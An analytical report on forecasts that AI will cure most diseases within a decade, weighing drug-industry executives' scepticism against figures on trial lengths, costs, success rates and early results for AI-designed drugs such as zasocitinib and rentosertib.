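David Ricks's first objection was to language models. In an interview that Fortune reported in March 2026, he said they are "not particularly good" at questions in biology and chemistry because they are "trained on the human language, not on the language of chemistry". He thinks the future lies in building a growing number of narrow models, each of which makes one kind of prediction from specialised data. AlphaFold, which Lilly uses, is one such model, but Ricks said that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps a thousandth of the problems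 his researchers face. On that view, the industry would need a great many such models, and nobody has yet collected the data for most of them.

Ricks's remark about language models judged the general AI models of early 2026. Claude's part in finding the new enzyme system, which Anthropic announced in September, is some evidence that he was already underrating them or that they have since improved. The choice between general and narrow models is also less stark than he made it sound, because a general model can run AlphaFold and read its output, as a biologist does. Its results would then depend on the quality of the narrow model, and therefore on that model's training data, but it would not have to learn the language of proteins from English prose.

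By November Ricks was giving other reasons. The day after the investor video appeared, he wrote on X that an end to the four diseases within a decade "would be amazing" but was "not likely". Besides how little is known about biology, he named "randomized human proof" as "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part of a project that takes longest. He was referring to trials that randomly assign patients to receive the new drug. He thought progress would probably be "steady and incremental". These objections would still apply even if a general AI model became better at chemistry than anyone at Lilly.

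### How much time could AI save?

Yancopoulos denied that AI would cut drug development from 15 years to five. Narasimhan, also a sceptic, thinks AI could reduce the average time from 12 years to eight within a decade. He also hopes that the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

Novartis has found that AI saves the most time before human trials begin. Stenlund reports that this early stage takes about four years on average and that AI can shorten it by up to two. Narasimhan expects to save four years in total, so at least two must come from the eight years of human trials and approval, a reduction of a quarter or more.

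At a success rate of 8%, a company must put 12 or 13 candidates into human trials for each medicine it gets approved. At 12%, it needs about eight. If Novartis started the same number of trials every year, it would get 50% more medicines approved, each four years sooner. That would be very valuable to a drug company. But 88% of candidates would still fail, and development times would average eight years only by about the date when Amodei expects the major diseases to be gone. A project that starts now and takes just eight years would finish in late 2034. To reach patients by 2036, a cure must therefore be in development already or start very soon, and be among the 12% of candidates that succeed.

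Narasimhan said regulators might relax their demands for trials if researchers could convince them that they can predict a drug's behaviour in the body with great confidence. This is closer to the view of Amodei, who expects better drugs and better predictions to shorten testing. But Narasimhan told the Financial Times that, for the period in question, researchers will still have to test compounds in animals and then in people.

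Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops cancer drugs, made a similar calculation in one of the posts that Marcus collected. He wrote that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s, so a cure for cancer in under a decade is very hard to imagine. He thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, as HIV now is for many people. Soriot of AstraZeneca expressed the mildest doubts of the group. He found talk of a cancer cure premature, which leaves open the possibility that AI will deliver one later.

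### What the drugmakers are buying

Drugmakers are investing in AI even though they doubt it will cure most diseases within a decade. Lilly's chief executive has been among the most persistent critics of the forecasts, yet the company is also one of the keenest buyers of AI. *Why big pharma is teaming up with AI giants* (Kell, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Lilly announced a supercomputer built with Nvidia chips, on which its scientists could use models trained on millions of experiments. In January 2026 Lilly and Nvidia said they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics, as 金融界 reports. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, describes the same project as a joint laboratory.

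Even if Lilly paid the whole billion dollars itself, the project would cost it at most $200 million a year on average over five years. That is less than 2% of the roughly $11 billion Lilly spent on research and development in 2024. An improvement of a few per cent in its research would justify the expense, and Ricks can expect that much without believing that cancer will be gone by 2036.

Lilly has also limited its risk in buying drug candidates. It agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion for rights to drugs that Insilico Medicine found with AI, according to the *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker*, an online digest. Only $115 million, about 4%, was due upfront. Most of the rest depends on the drugs passing through development, winning approval and selling. Drug companies often buy candidates this way, whoever discovered them. Lilly stands to earn more than it pays if the drugs succeed, and would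 lose a fairly small sum if they failed in trials.

Other companies have made agreements with the AI labs themselves. Novo Nordisk works with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, Kell reports. Sanofi, OpenAI and the drug developer Formation Bio are building software for drug development together, according to IntuitionLabs. 金融界 reports that Bristol Myers Squibb also has an agreement with one of the two labs but does not specify which. Hassabis's Isomorphic Labs has partnerships with Lilly and Novartis, and Lichtenberg reports that Novartis expanded its partnership in 2025. Narasimhan rejects the forecasts of both Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but his company is a customer of Isomorphic and he is a director of Anthropic.

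Pfizer seems to use AI mostly for everyday work. Chris Boshoff, its chief scientific officer, told *MIT Technology Review* that the company uses AI "for everything", Newsroom America reports. His examples included drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where Pfizer sells drugs. Pfizer has also built a generative model called FLOWR. Boshoff aims to double the number of promising drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage studies, which is more ambitious than Narasimhan's hope for Novartis, but he said "This isn't solved in a day by AI".

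Bijan Salehizadeh, who invests in health companies, had worried in September that AI would help only with this sort of work. He told Primack and Rychlewski that phase 2 and phase 3 trials cost the most, and that he expected AI to help with statistics and with writing documents for regulators. He did not expect it to help with "the big stuff", by which he meant finding patients at hundreds or thousands of hospitals around the world, negotiating with each site and monitoring the data. Pfizer's examples fit his description fairly well. They save money and staff time, but cancer patients might not notice any difference for years.

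Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* presents the company's use of AI as a series of small improvements, each "valuable on its own and collectively transformative". The company hopes for fewer rounds of design and shorter cycles. These goals are consistent with Narasimhan's view, because the company expects AI to improve an existing process, which does not require understanding the other 95% of the body.

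### How much investors have put in

Investors have put far more than Lilly's billion into AI drug companies, though the totals are hard to compare. Venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion this decade, according to data from PitchBook that Primack and Rychlewski cite. 金融界 reports that the consultancy McKinsey counted $8.4 billion from venture capital and private equity in 2025 alone, about twice the 2023 total.

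Yet Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (September 2025) described investors as losing confidence. It cited different PitchBook figures, which showed venture investment peaking at about $1.8 billion in 2021 and reaching about half that so far in 2025. Even seven years at the peak rate would total less than $13 billion, so these figures must cover a much narrower group of companies than the $40 billion does. Whether investment rose or fell in 2025 seems to depend on which companies are counted. In any case, investment is evidence of what investors hope for, but Primack and Rychlewski noted that few of the resulting medicines had got beyond phase 2.

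### AI companies that want to make drugs

AI companies have also begun buying biotech companies. 金融界 reports that Anthropic acquired two in 2026, first one that had been operating in secret and then a one-person company that ran almost entirely on AI. The Financial Times and *MIT Technology Review* have also reported that Anthropic is buying biotech firms. Anthropic is also building its own laboratories, according to קאהאן, and has been hiring biologists. OpenAI announced in October that it was buying a company that uses AI to discover drugs, but 金融界 is the only source here for that purchase and doesn't name the company.

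These purchases fit Amodei's view that AI must run experiments as well as analyse data. By building a laboratory, Anthropic also partly concedes to the sceptics that much of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet and has to come from experiments. It would have little use for a laboratory if a general AI model could produce medicines from the published literature.

A drug company needs more than a laboratory. It also needs factories, people who know how to deal with regulators, and several thousand sales staff. *MIT Technology Review* pointed out that the technology industry has never created a successful drug company, Newsroom America reports. Anthropic could avoid most of this work by selling its drug candidates to an established firm, as many small biotech companies do. But its discoveries would then go through the same trials as everyone else's, often run by the companies whose executives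 doubt the forecast.

### What the drugmakers stand to gain

Novo Nordisk, for example, now works with Anthropic, which may one day compete with it, and executives in that position have a reason to play down what a potential competitor can do. Drugmakers in general also have a reason to insist that medicines are slow and difficult to make, because they justify high prices by pointing to the cost of development and the many drug candidates that fail. Those prices would be much harder to defend if AI made cures quick and cheap to develop.

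Leiden, too, had investors to persuade. In July, Bell (2026) reported in *Vertex was sole bidder in high-premium Crinetics acquisition* that no other company had bid for Crinetics, which was set to become Vertex's largest purchase. Analysts expected shareholders to ask again whether Vertex had paid too much. Four months later, Leiden argued in Fortune that Vertex buys only what fits its strategy, and that its strategy works unusually well. The argument may be correct, but it was useful to him with shareholders as well as in the dispute over AI.

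Ricks's preference for narrow models trained on special data also suits his company, because Lilly owns a lot of such data. Its private records would lose some of their value if general AI models turned out to be sufficient. Lilly gives smaller biotech firms access to some of its models through a platform called TuneLab. Diogo Rau, Lilly's chief information and digital officer, told Kell that a model with general knowledge of the life sciences was not enough and that Lilly wanted "one that knows Lilly". But he also said the company wanted "a new molecule that’s going to change the world in another six months", though he accepted that science takes time.

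None of this explains Narasimhan very well. He joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, as Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報) reported in *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026), and he disputed the company's forecast only four days after its shares began trading. On that first day, 19 November, Amodei had returned to something like the essay's wording, saying that sufficiently powerful AI working with people could achieve a century of scientific and medical progress in ten years. Narasimhan could have endorsed that conditional version without embarrassment. Instead he said that the truth probably lies somewhere between the AI companies' hopes and the drug industry's doubts. Concern that his own shareholders would hold him to any date he gave doesn't explain this either, because it would have been a reason to say nothing, and he gave figures.

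People outside the drug companies are similarly divided. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor at Arch Venture Partners, told Primack and Rychlewski that AI "will fundamentally disrupt the industry", but only once researchers have more data on cells and populations, and eventually quantum computers. He also wants faster regulation. Rod Wong, a doctor whose post Marcus reproduced, calls himself an "AI bull" and expects drug development to take much less time. But he suggested that somebody send Amodei a chart of the steps involved, because developers are not allowed to skip some of them, such as tests in mice and clinical trials.

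## Where do the years of drug development go, and how many could AI save?

Most of the years in drug development come after human testing begins, but AI has so far saved time mainly before that point. How soon patients get a new medicine therefore depends largely on trials and approval, and most drug candidates that enter trials fail.

### How long each stage takes

Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA runs trials for drugmakers and sells them data, so it has first-hand knowledge of the figures but also profits from offering to improve them. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by one of IQVIA's presidents, gives medians of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the 2025 increase more than reversed the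 previous year's improvement. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 a year before. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the idle time between trials also grew by three months. Any time AI saved drugmakers in 2025 was not enough to shorten development overall.

An older study, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), found that the median trial lasted 1.6 years in phase 1, 2.9 in phase 2 and 3.8 in phase 3. Cancer drugs spent a median of 13.1 years in trials, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years for drugs for other diseases. These totals are sums of the phases, so they overstate the time when phases overlap. In another widely used study, the phase averages add up to three years more than the drugs actually spent in trials, according to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a newsletter's notes to an essay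 on drug discovery.

Regulatory review accounts for little of the delay. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), so even an instant review would save less than a year. OpenAI calls clinical trials the real bottleneck, so it is closer to the drugmakers on this point than the public argument suggests.

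### What each stage costs

Estimates of the cost of a new drug range from a few hundred million dollars to several billion. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million and a range of $318 million to $2.8 billion, while OpenAI uses $2.6 billion. Much of the difference comes from which costs people include. The $2.6 billion matches a 2016 estimate by DiMasi and colleagues, nearly half of which was the return investors gave up while waiting for the drug. Most estimates also spread the cost of failed drugs across the successful ones. Failures account for roughly 75% of research and development spending, according to Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*.

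The usual source for the cost of each stage is a model that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. They estimated that a candidate costs about $5 million in preclinical testing, $15 million in phase 1, $40 million in phase 2 and $150 million in phase 3. These are 2008 prices, and today's are higher, but the proportions are still useful. With failures included, they estimated that work before human testing accounts for about a third of the total cost. This work also takes up roughly a third of the time.

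### How many candidates pass

Wong and colleagues tracked more than 21,000 compounds in trials between 2000 and 2015 and found that 13.8% of development programmes got from phase 1 to approval. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against five cancers counts as five programmes. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023 and found a success rate of 6.7%. Earlier editions of the analysis had found 10.4%, then 9.6%, then 7.9%.

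| Stage | Typical length (Paul's model) | Cost per candidate (Paul's model) | Share that passed, 2000–2015 (Wong and colleagues) | Share that passed, 2014–2023 (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical testing | 1 year | $5 million | not covered | not covered |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | $15 million | 66.4% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | $40 million | 58.3% | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | $150 million | 59.0%, including review | 55.0% |
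| Review and launch | 1.5 years | $40 million | included in phase 3 | 91.8% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 8 years | | 13.8% | 6.7% |

The gap between 13.8% and 6.7% comes partly from how drugs are counted. Trial databases are incomplete, so when a drug appears in phases 1 and 3 with no record of phase 2, Wong and colleagues assume it passed phase 2. When they applied the more common method, which counts only recorded steps, to the same data, the overall success rate fell from 13.8% to 6.9%. Counting each drug only for its developer's main intended disease raised the rate to 21.6%.

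Multiplying Wong's three phase rates gives about 23%, not 13.8%. The 13.8% is lower because it leaves out programmes that were still running when the data ended, many of which had already passed a phase, but counts programmes of the same age that had failed early. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* instead combines the results of phases completed in a single year, and gives 10.8% for 2023. Published figures can therefore support both Leiden's statement that more than 90% of drugs fail and his headline's 10% to 20% success rate for the industry.

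Some of the decline is probably real. Filipova and colleagues combined 25 publications on failure rates and found that about 80% of candidates entering trials in the 1980s failed, compared with about 91% in the 2010s and close to 90% in the 1960s. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, which is a reason for caution about the paper's case against animal tests, but the failure rates come from other people's studies.

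Chancellor has a more encouraging explanation for part of the fall. Companies now look for early signs of benefit in phase 1 and drop weak candidates before the expensive trials, so the share of candidates passing phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. But if this were the whole explanation, the candidates that passed should have done better in phases 2 and 3, and they did worse.

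The success rate also depends on the disease. In Chancellor's data, it was 19.1% for blood disorders, 8.8% for psychiatric disorders, 6.0% for heart and circulatory disease, 5.3% for neurological disorders (including Alzheimer's) and 4.7% for cancer. Three of the four groups that Amodei named in the investor video are below the average for all diseases. Wong and colleagues also found the lowest rate for cancer, at 3.4%, but their rate for heart and circulatory disease was 25.5%, so the order of the other groups is less certain.

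### Why candidates fail

Most candidates fail because they don't help patients enough. Deep Phenotype cites a study by Hwang and colleagues of 640 new drugs that entered their decisive late trials between 1998 and 2008. Just over half failed. Of those, 57% failed for lack of benefit, 17% because they were unsafe and 22% for commercial or financial reasons. Filipova and colleagues, who looked at all phases since the 1960s, attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes and about 23% to business and other reasons. Biological and business reasons overlap, since a company that drops a drug because it works no better than a rival's may well record that as a business decision.

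Leiden blamed most failures on the wrong target, but a drug may also fail because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, or because the trial had too few patients or used the wrong dose. AI that designs better molecules could help more of the drug reach the tissue.

The industry has already greatly reduced one molecular cause of failure. In 1991 about 40% of failures happened because the body absorbed the drug poorly or broke it down too fast. Chemists learned to test for this early, and by 2000 the share was about 10%, Deep Phenotype reports. Yet the figures that Filipova and colleagues collected show no improvement in the overall failure rate between the 1990s and the 2000s. Candidates that would once have failed for this reason presumably failed for another.

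AstraZeneca had more success after it began choosing projects with stricter checks on the target, on whether the drug reached the tissue and on which patients to treat. The share of its candidates that completed phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–10 to 19% in 2012–16. The company says most of the remaining failures came from a wrong idea about the disease. Drugs whose targets are supported by human genetic evidence are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, which also suggests that success depends on understanding the disease.

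### Making one part of the process faster

A hypothetical drug takes 12 years to develop: four before human testing, seven in trials and one in review. If AI makes the work before human testing ten times as fast, the total falls to 0.4 + 7 + 1 = 8.4 years, so the whole process is only 1.43 times as fast.

Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors when only part of it can use them. If p is the share of the time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

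speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Early work takes 4 of the 12 years, so p is 4/12. With s at 10, the speed-up is 1 / (0.667 + 0.033) = 1.43. Making s larger hardly helps, because even an AI that did all the early work instantly would leave eight years, a speed-up of 1.5.

For a drug to arrive ten times sooner, the whole process would have to take 1.2 years, and review alone takes a year. Amodei's tenfold figure was for discoveries, and he argued separately that trials of very good drugs might need only about a year. If he is right about both, the total would be 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4 years, five times as fast as now. Nearly all of the further gain comes from the shorter trials, so his forecast depends more on that assumption than on how capable the AI is in the laboratory.

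The newsletter Deep Phenotype divides the 108 months from choosing a candidate to selling the drug into 54 months of treating and following patients, 26 of administration and recruitment, 16 of review and 12 of preclinical work. It assumes that AI could remove 40% to 60% of the time for administration and recruitment, 10% to 25% of the preclinical work, and none of the rest. That would save 12 to 19 months, or 11% to 17% of the total. The newsletter presents this as its own estimate, and it leaves out the years of searching for a target and a compound, where AI has the most to offer. The result also follows directly from the assumption that AI cannot shorten the 54 months of treatment and follow-up, which Amodei disputes.

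### More drugs without faster drugs

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single drug can be developed, but not how many drugs are approved each year. Over the long run, annual approvals equal the number of candidates entering trials each year multiplied by their success rate. If 500 candidates enter each year and 10% succeed, regulators approve 50 drugs a year. If 20% succeed, they approve 100, even if trials take just as long.

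A higher success rate is therefore probably the most valuable thing AI could offer a drug company. It would also help people waiting for a drug for one particular disease. If ten candidates for that disease are in trials and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. At 20% each, it is 89%. So far, the evidence that AI raises success rates is limited to phase 1 trials at small companies (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).

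AI could also increase approvals by supplying more candidates at once, as Amodei's millions of AI biologists might. But testing each one takes patients, hospitals and money. At the prices in Paul's model and Chancellor's success rates, taking 100 candidates from phase 1 through review would cost about $5.7 billion, even if AI supplied them free, and produce six or seven approved drugs at roughly $850 million each. Doubling the phase 2 success rate, from 28% to 56%, would cut the cost per drug to about $600 million, because there would be fewer failures to pay for per approval.

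A shortage of patients may limit trials before a shortage of money does. Slow recruitment is the most common reason for ending a trial early, Deep Phenotype notes, and average recruitment time in phase 3 trials had already risen from about 13 months in 2008–11 to about 18 in 2016–19. If many more candidates for the same disease entered trials together, they would compete for the same patients, and each trial could take longer. Each drug might then take more years to develop, even if more drugs were finished each year.

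The past decade partly tested what more drug candidates can achieve. The number of active drug programmes nearly doubled, from about 11,000 in 2015 to about 21,000 at the end of 2024, according to L.E.K. Consulting figures cited in Deep Phenotype. Approvals rose by less, and Chancellor found that the success rate fell. One reason may be that many companies pursued the same targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, and only 30 new targets entered the pipeline that year, compared with around 100 a year before the pandemic. If AI supplied thousands more candidates for those 37 targets, patients with untreated diseases would gain very little.

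### Why better tools have not made drugs cheaper

Drug research became less productive for decades even as its tools improved greatly. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that reading DNA has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a total fall of roughly 100-fold. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

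OpenAI cites Eroom's law as a reason medicine needs AI. A sceptic could just as easily cite it as a reason to doubt that AI will help, since none of the earlier tools reversed the trend. Who is right depends on why drugs became so expensive to develop.

Rising standards are part of the answer. Since 1962 American law has required companies to prove that a drug works, not only that it is safe, and each good drug makes it harder for the next one to be an improvement. Many people also say that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley think this explanation is close to circular, because people judge how easy a drug was to find by how little it cost to find. They suggest instead that the tests researchers use to choose candidates have become worse at predicting what happens in patients.

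Researchers can't try every compound in people, so they use substitutes, such as a protein in a dish, a cell culture or a mouse. Predictive validity is how well results from such a substitute predict what a drug will do in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure it as the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results in people. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and 0 means that using it is no better than picking candidates at random.

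In the simplest version of their model, every candidate has a test score Y and a true value R, both of which follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the predictive validity. The company takes a candidate forward if Y is above some threshold y, and the drug works if R is above another threshold r. The share of chosen candidates that work is then

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y).

Screening more compounds lets the company take only the very best scorers, but if the test is poor, many of those won't work in patients. Suppose one compound in 100 would work, and the company takes the top one in every 1,000. If the correlation between test scores and how well compounds work in patients is 0.4, about 14% of its choices work. Screening ten times as many compounds and taking the top one in 10,000 raises that to 21%, while keeping to 1,000 and improving the correlation to 0.5 raises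 it to 23%. A correlation of 0.6 gives 35%, compared with 28% from screening 100 times as many compounds with the original test.

The history of antibiotics fits the model. In the 1930s, researchers tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals and found useful drugs. Around 2000, companies tested about ten million compounds against single bacterial proteins and had less success, according to Scannell, Bosley and colleagues in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Hepatitis C is a more hopeful case. Once researchers could get the virus's genetic material to copy itself in cell cultures, they had a good test for predicting results in patients, and effective drugs followed.

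Scannell and Bosley also explain why the average test would get worse over time. A good test leads to good drugs, and then the disease no longer needs much research. Tests of stomach acid led to excellent ulcer drugs, after which companies had little reason to keep using the tests. Poor tests stay in use for decades because the diseases they target remain unsolved. Alzheimer's disease is a clear example. Deep Phenotype cites a 2025 comparison in which the two most widely used types of mouse reproduced only about 30% of the protein changes that the disease causes in people.

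The arithmetic is sound, but the decline in predictive validity is a hypothesis. Researchers can rarely measure it, because they never learn which of the candidates they rejected would have worked in patients. The model also applies mainly to choices made before human trials, when good candidates are rare. The industry's record since 2010 gives the idea some support. Approvals have risen, and some researchers credit this partly to better genetic evidence and a focus on diseases that laboratories can model well, although *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) still describes a drug as costing 100 times more than in 1950.

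Drug Target Review, which published the second part of Scannell and Singh's article, names Vertex, Regeneron and AstraZeneca as companies that improved their results in this way. The three executives whose doubts the Journal reported, Leiden, Yancopoulos and Soriot, are from these companies. All three have seen careful choices of disease and target work, which may be why offers to search through compounds faster don't impress them.

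AI could supply more candidate drugs or improve the tests used to choose among them. On this argument, a system that designs a million molecules for a given target will disappoint unless the tests are good. A system that predicted patients' responses even slightly better than a mouse does could be worth far more. Scannell and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.1 in correlation might be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters phase 1. Amodei expects AI to invent better ways of measuring, which is the right kind of improvement. But showing that a new test has a correlation of 0.7 rather than 0.5 would take results in people from hundreds of candidates, and the pace of trials limits how quickly those results arrive.

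### What could be approved by 2036

Amodei's "less than a decade" runs out in November 2036. A drug that needs seven years of trials and one of review must therefore enter phase 1 by November 2028. With the usual four years of earlier work, its developers would have had to start by November 2024. If AI does that work ten times faster, they can start as late as mid-2028. This helps Amodei's side, because it gives AI systems another year and a half to improve before the last projects have to begin.

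Longer estimates of trial time leave much less time to discover drugs that could be approved by 2036. If IQVIA's median of 10 years covers everything up to approval, a typical drug approved in 2036 has to enter trials about now. If a cancer drug takes the 13.1 years that Wong and colleagues found, plus a year for review, it would have had to enter trials in 2022. Some drugs are faster than the median, and an outstanding one may be much faster, but most of the cancer drugs that regulators approve by 2036 will probably be ones that companies have already discovered.

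The number of new drugs reaching the market is fairly predictable for the next few years. The FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year in 2000–2010, 34 in 2011–2017 and about 50 in 2018–2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. It approved 46 in 2025. Based on drugs already in late trials, the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 new substances a year to reach the market worldwide over the next five years.

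A few exceptionally good drugs would matter more than the total number of approvals for the four groups of diseases in the investor video, but the total matters a great deal for Amodei's September claim about "most diseases". About 9,500 rare diseases have no approved treatment. Even if every new drug treated a different one of them, 50 approvals a year would take 90 years to raise the share of rare diseases with a treatment from 5% to half. Progress could be slower because many new drugs are for diseases that already have a treatment, or faster because a single drug can treat several diseases and an adaptable gene-editing method might treat many. Ten times as many approvals would cut the 90 years to nine. But if ten times as many good candidates entered trials tomorrow, the extra approvals would not begin until about the end of 2034.

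## How have AI-designed drugs done in human trials?

As of 25 November 2026, neither American nor European regulators had approved a drug discovered by AI, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website that tracks approvals. The first approval could come within months if a psoriasis drug designed mostly through computer simulation counts as discovered by AI.

### How many are in trials

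Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 treatments from 63 companies that had entered human trials by July 2025. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2. These counts are not success rates, because some trials were still running and a drug can complete a phase without passing it.

The researchers counted "AI-enabled" treatments, a broad category. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), which reports their results, notes that such counts mix drugs whose target and molecule both came from AI with drugs for which AI only sped up an ordinary search. IntuitionLabs itself counts a drug if its developer credits AI with much of the work of finding the target or designing the molecule, so it relies on the word of companies that attract investors by using AI. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* has the strictest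 rule, under which AI must have found both the target and the molecule.

Medspark, an industry publication, counted more than 173 AI-designed programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023, IntuitionLabs reports. But Boston Consulting Group (BCG) counted at least 75 drugs and vaccines in January 2024, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026). Much of Medspark's sevenfold growth therefore probably comes from differences in counting. The press sometimes cites a larger figure from the FDA, which says it has received over 500 drug applications and other filings with an AI component since 2016. But an August article on 凤凰网 explains that companies may have used AI only to choose a dose or check quality in a factory.

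### Zasocitinib and other borderline cases

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily tablet for psoriasis, in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that immune cells use to pass on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it using software from the company Schrödinger, as Pharma Now reports, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion.

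Schrödinger's software uses physics to calculate how tightly a proposed molecule would bind to its target, while machine learning finds patterns in data about earlier molecules. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* says that Nimbus used both methods and that the drug's status as AI-designed is disputed. The project began around 2016, before the generative AI that most people now associate with the term "AI".

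In a phase 3 psoriasis trial, zasocitinib outperformed Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long its effect lasts. She led the trial, so she is well informed but not neutral. The FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

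This is good evidence that computation can produce a better molecule. It is little evidence of whether AI can find the cause of a disease, because Sotyktu, on the market since 2022, had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients. Zasocitinib also controls psoriasis without curing it.

GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI, also has a previously known target, a protein called TSLP. Doctors already prescribe another antibody against TSLP, and GB-0895's main improvement is that it stays in the body much longer. In a phase 1 trial with 96 patients, the amount in the blood took about 89 days to fall by half. IntuitionLabs reports that two phase 3 trials, with about 1,600 patients in total, began in December 2025.

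Moderna and Merck have a more impressive late-stage result, but it is harder to classify. In August 2026 they announced that their personalised cancer vaccine had met its main endpoint in a phase 3 trial in melanoma. An algorithm selects which mutations in each patient's tumour the vaccine will prompt the immune system to attack. As Primack and Rychlewski note, AI is used here to tailor treatment to individual patients, not to develop one drug for everyone with a disease. If regulators approve the vaccine, AI will be a necessary part of a cancer treatment, whether or not the vaccine counts as AI-designed.

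### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, PharmaVoice reports, and existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it.

Insilico first used AI to rank possible targets by how strongly existing data connected them to scarring. This led the company to TNIK, an enzyme that scientists had long been studying, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the researchers. Blocking it in this disease was a new idea. A generative model then proposed molecules to fit the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecules had to bond to one particular point on TNIK and fill a deep pocket beside it.

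The project took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing, according to Insilico's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This usually takes three to five years. When the drug entered phase 1 in February 2022, Insilico said the project had taken 30 months. In a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people, the drug was safe enough to continue testing.

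The phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, took place in China. Doctors randomly assigned 71 people to four groups of about 18. Three groups took rentosertib for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Patients also continued their usual treatment. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after breathing in fully.

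Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml on average, and patients on placebo lost 20.3 ml. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares the gain with a threshold of about 80 ml, the smallest change that patients notice.

But with so few patients, these averages are very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true averages that fits the data, of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from these puts the difference between the groups between −10 and 250 ml, so the trial did not quite rule out that the drug had no effect on lung capacity. The 60 mg group was also one of three given rentosertib, so the drug had three chances to look good by luck.

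Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported that their coughing improved. The twelve-week trial was too short to determine whether the drug helped patients live longer.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip phase 2b, a larger trial that companies often use to choose the dose, and go straight to phase 3 in China. The phase 3 trial is expected to enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals and compare rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks, according to Respiratory Therapy. If half the patients take the drug, each group will be about nine times as large as in phase 2a, so the uncertainty in the results should be about a third as great.

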